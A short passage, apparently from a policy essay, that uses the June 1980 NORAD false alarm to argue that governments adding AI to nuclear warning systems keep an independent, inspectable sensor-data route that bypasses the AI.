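None of these promises specifies how much time or separate evidence the person in control must have. The officers of June 1980 were in full control, and their most useful evidence was the sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. A government that adds AI to its warning system could commit to keeping a similar route for sensor data that bypasses the AI, and its own inspectors could check that the route works.
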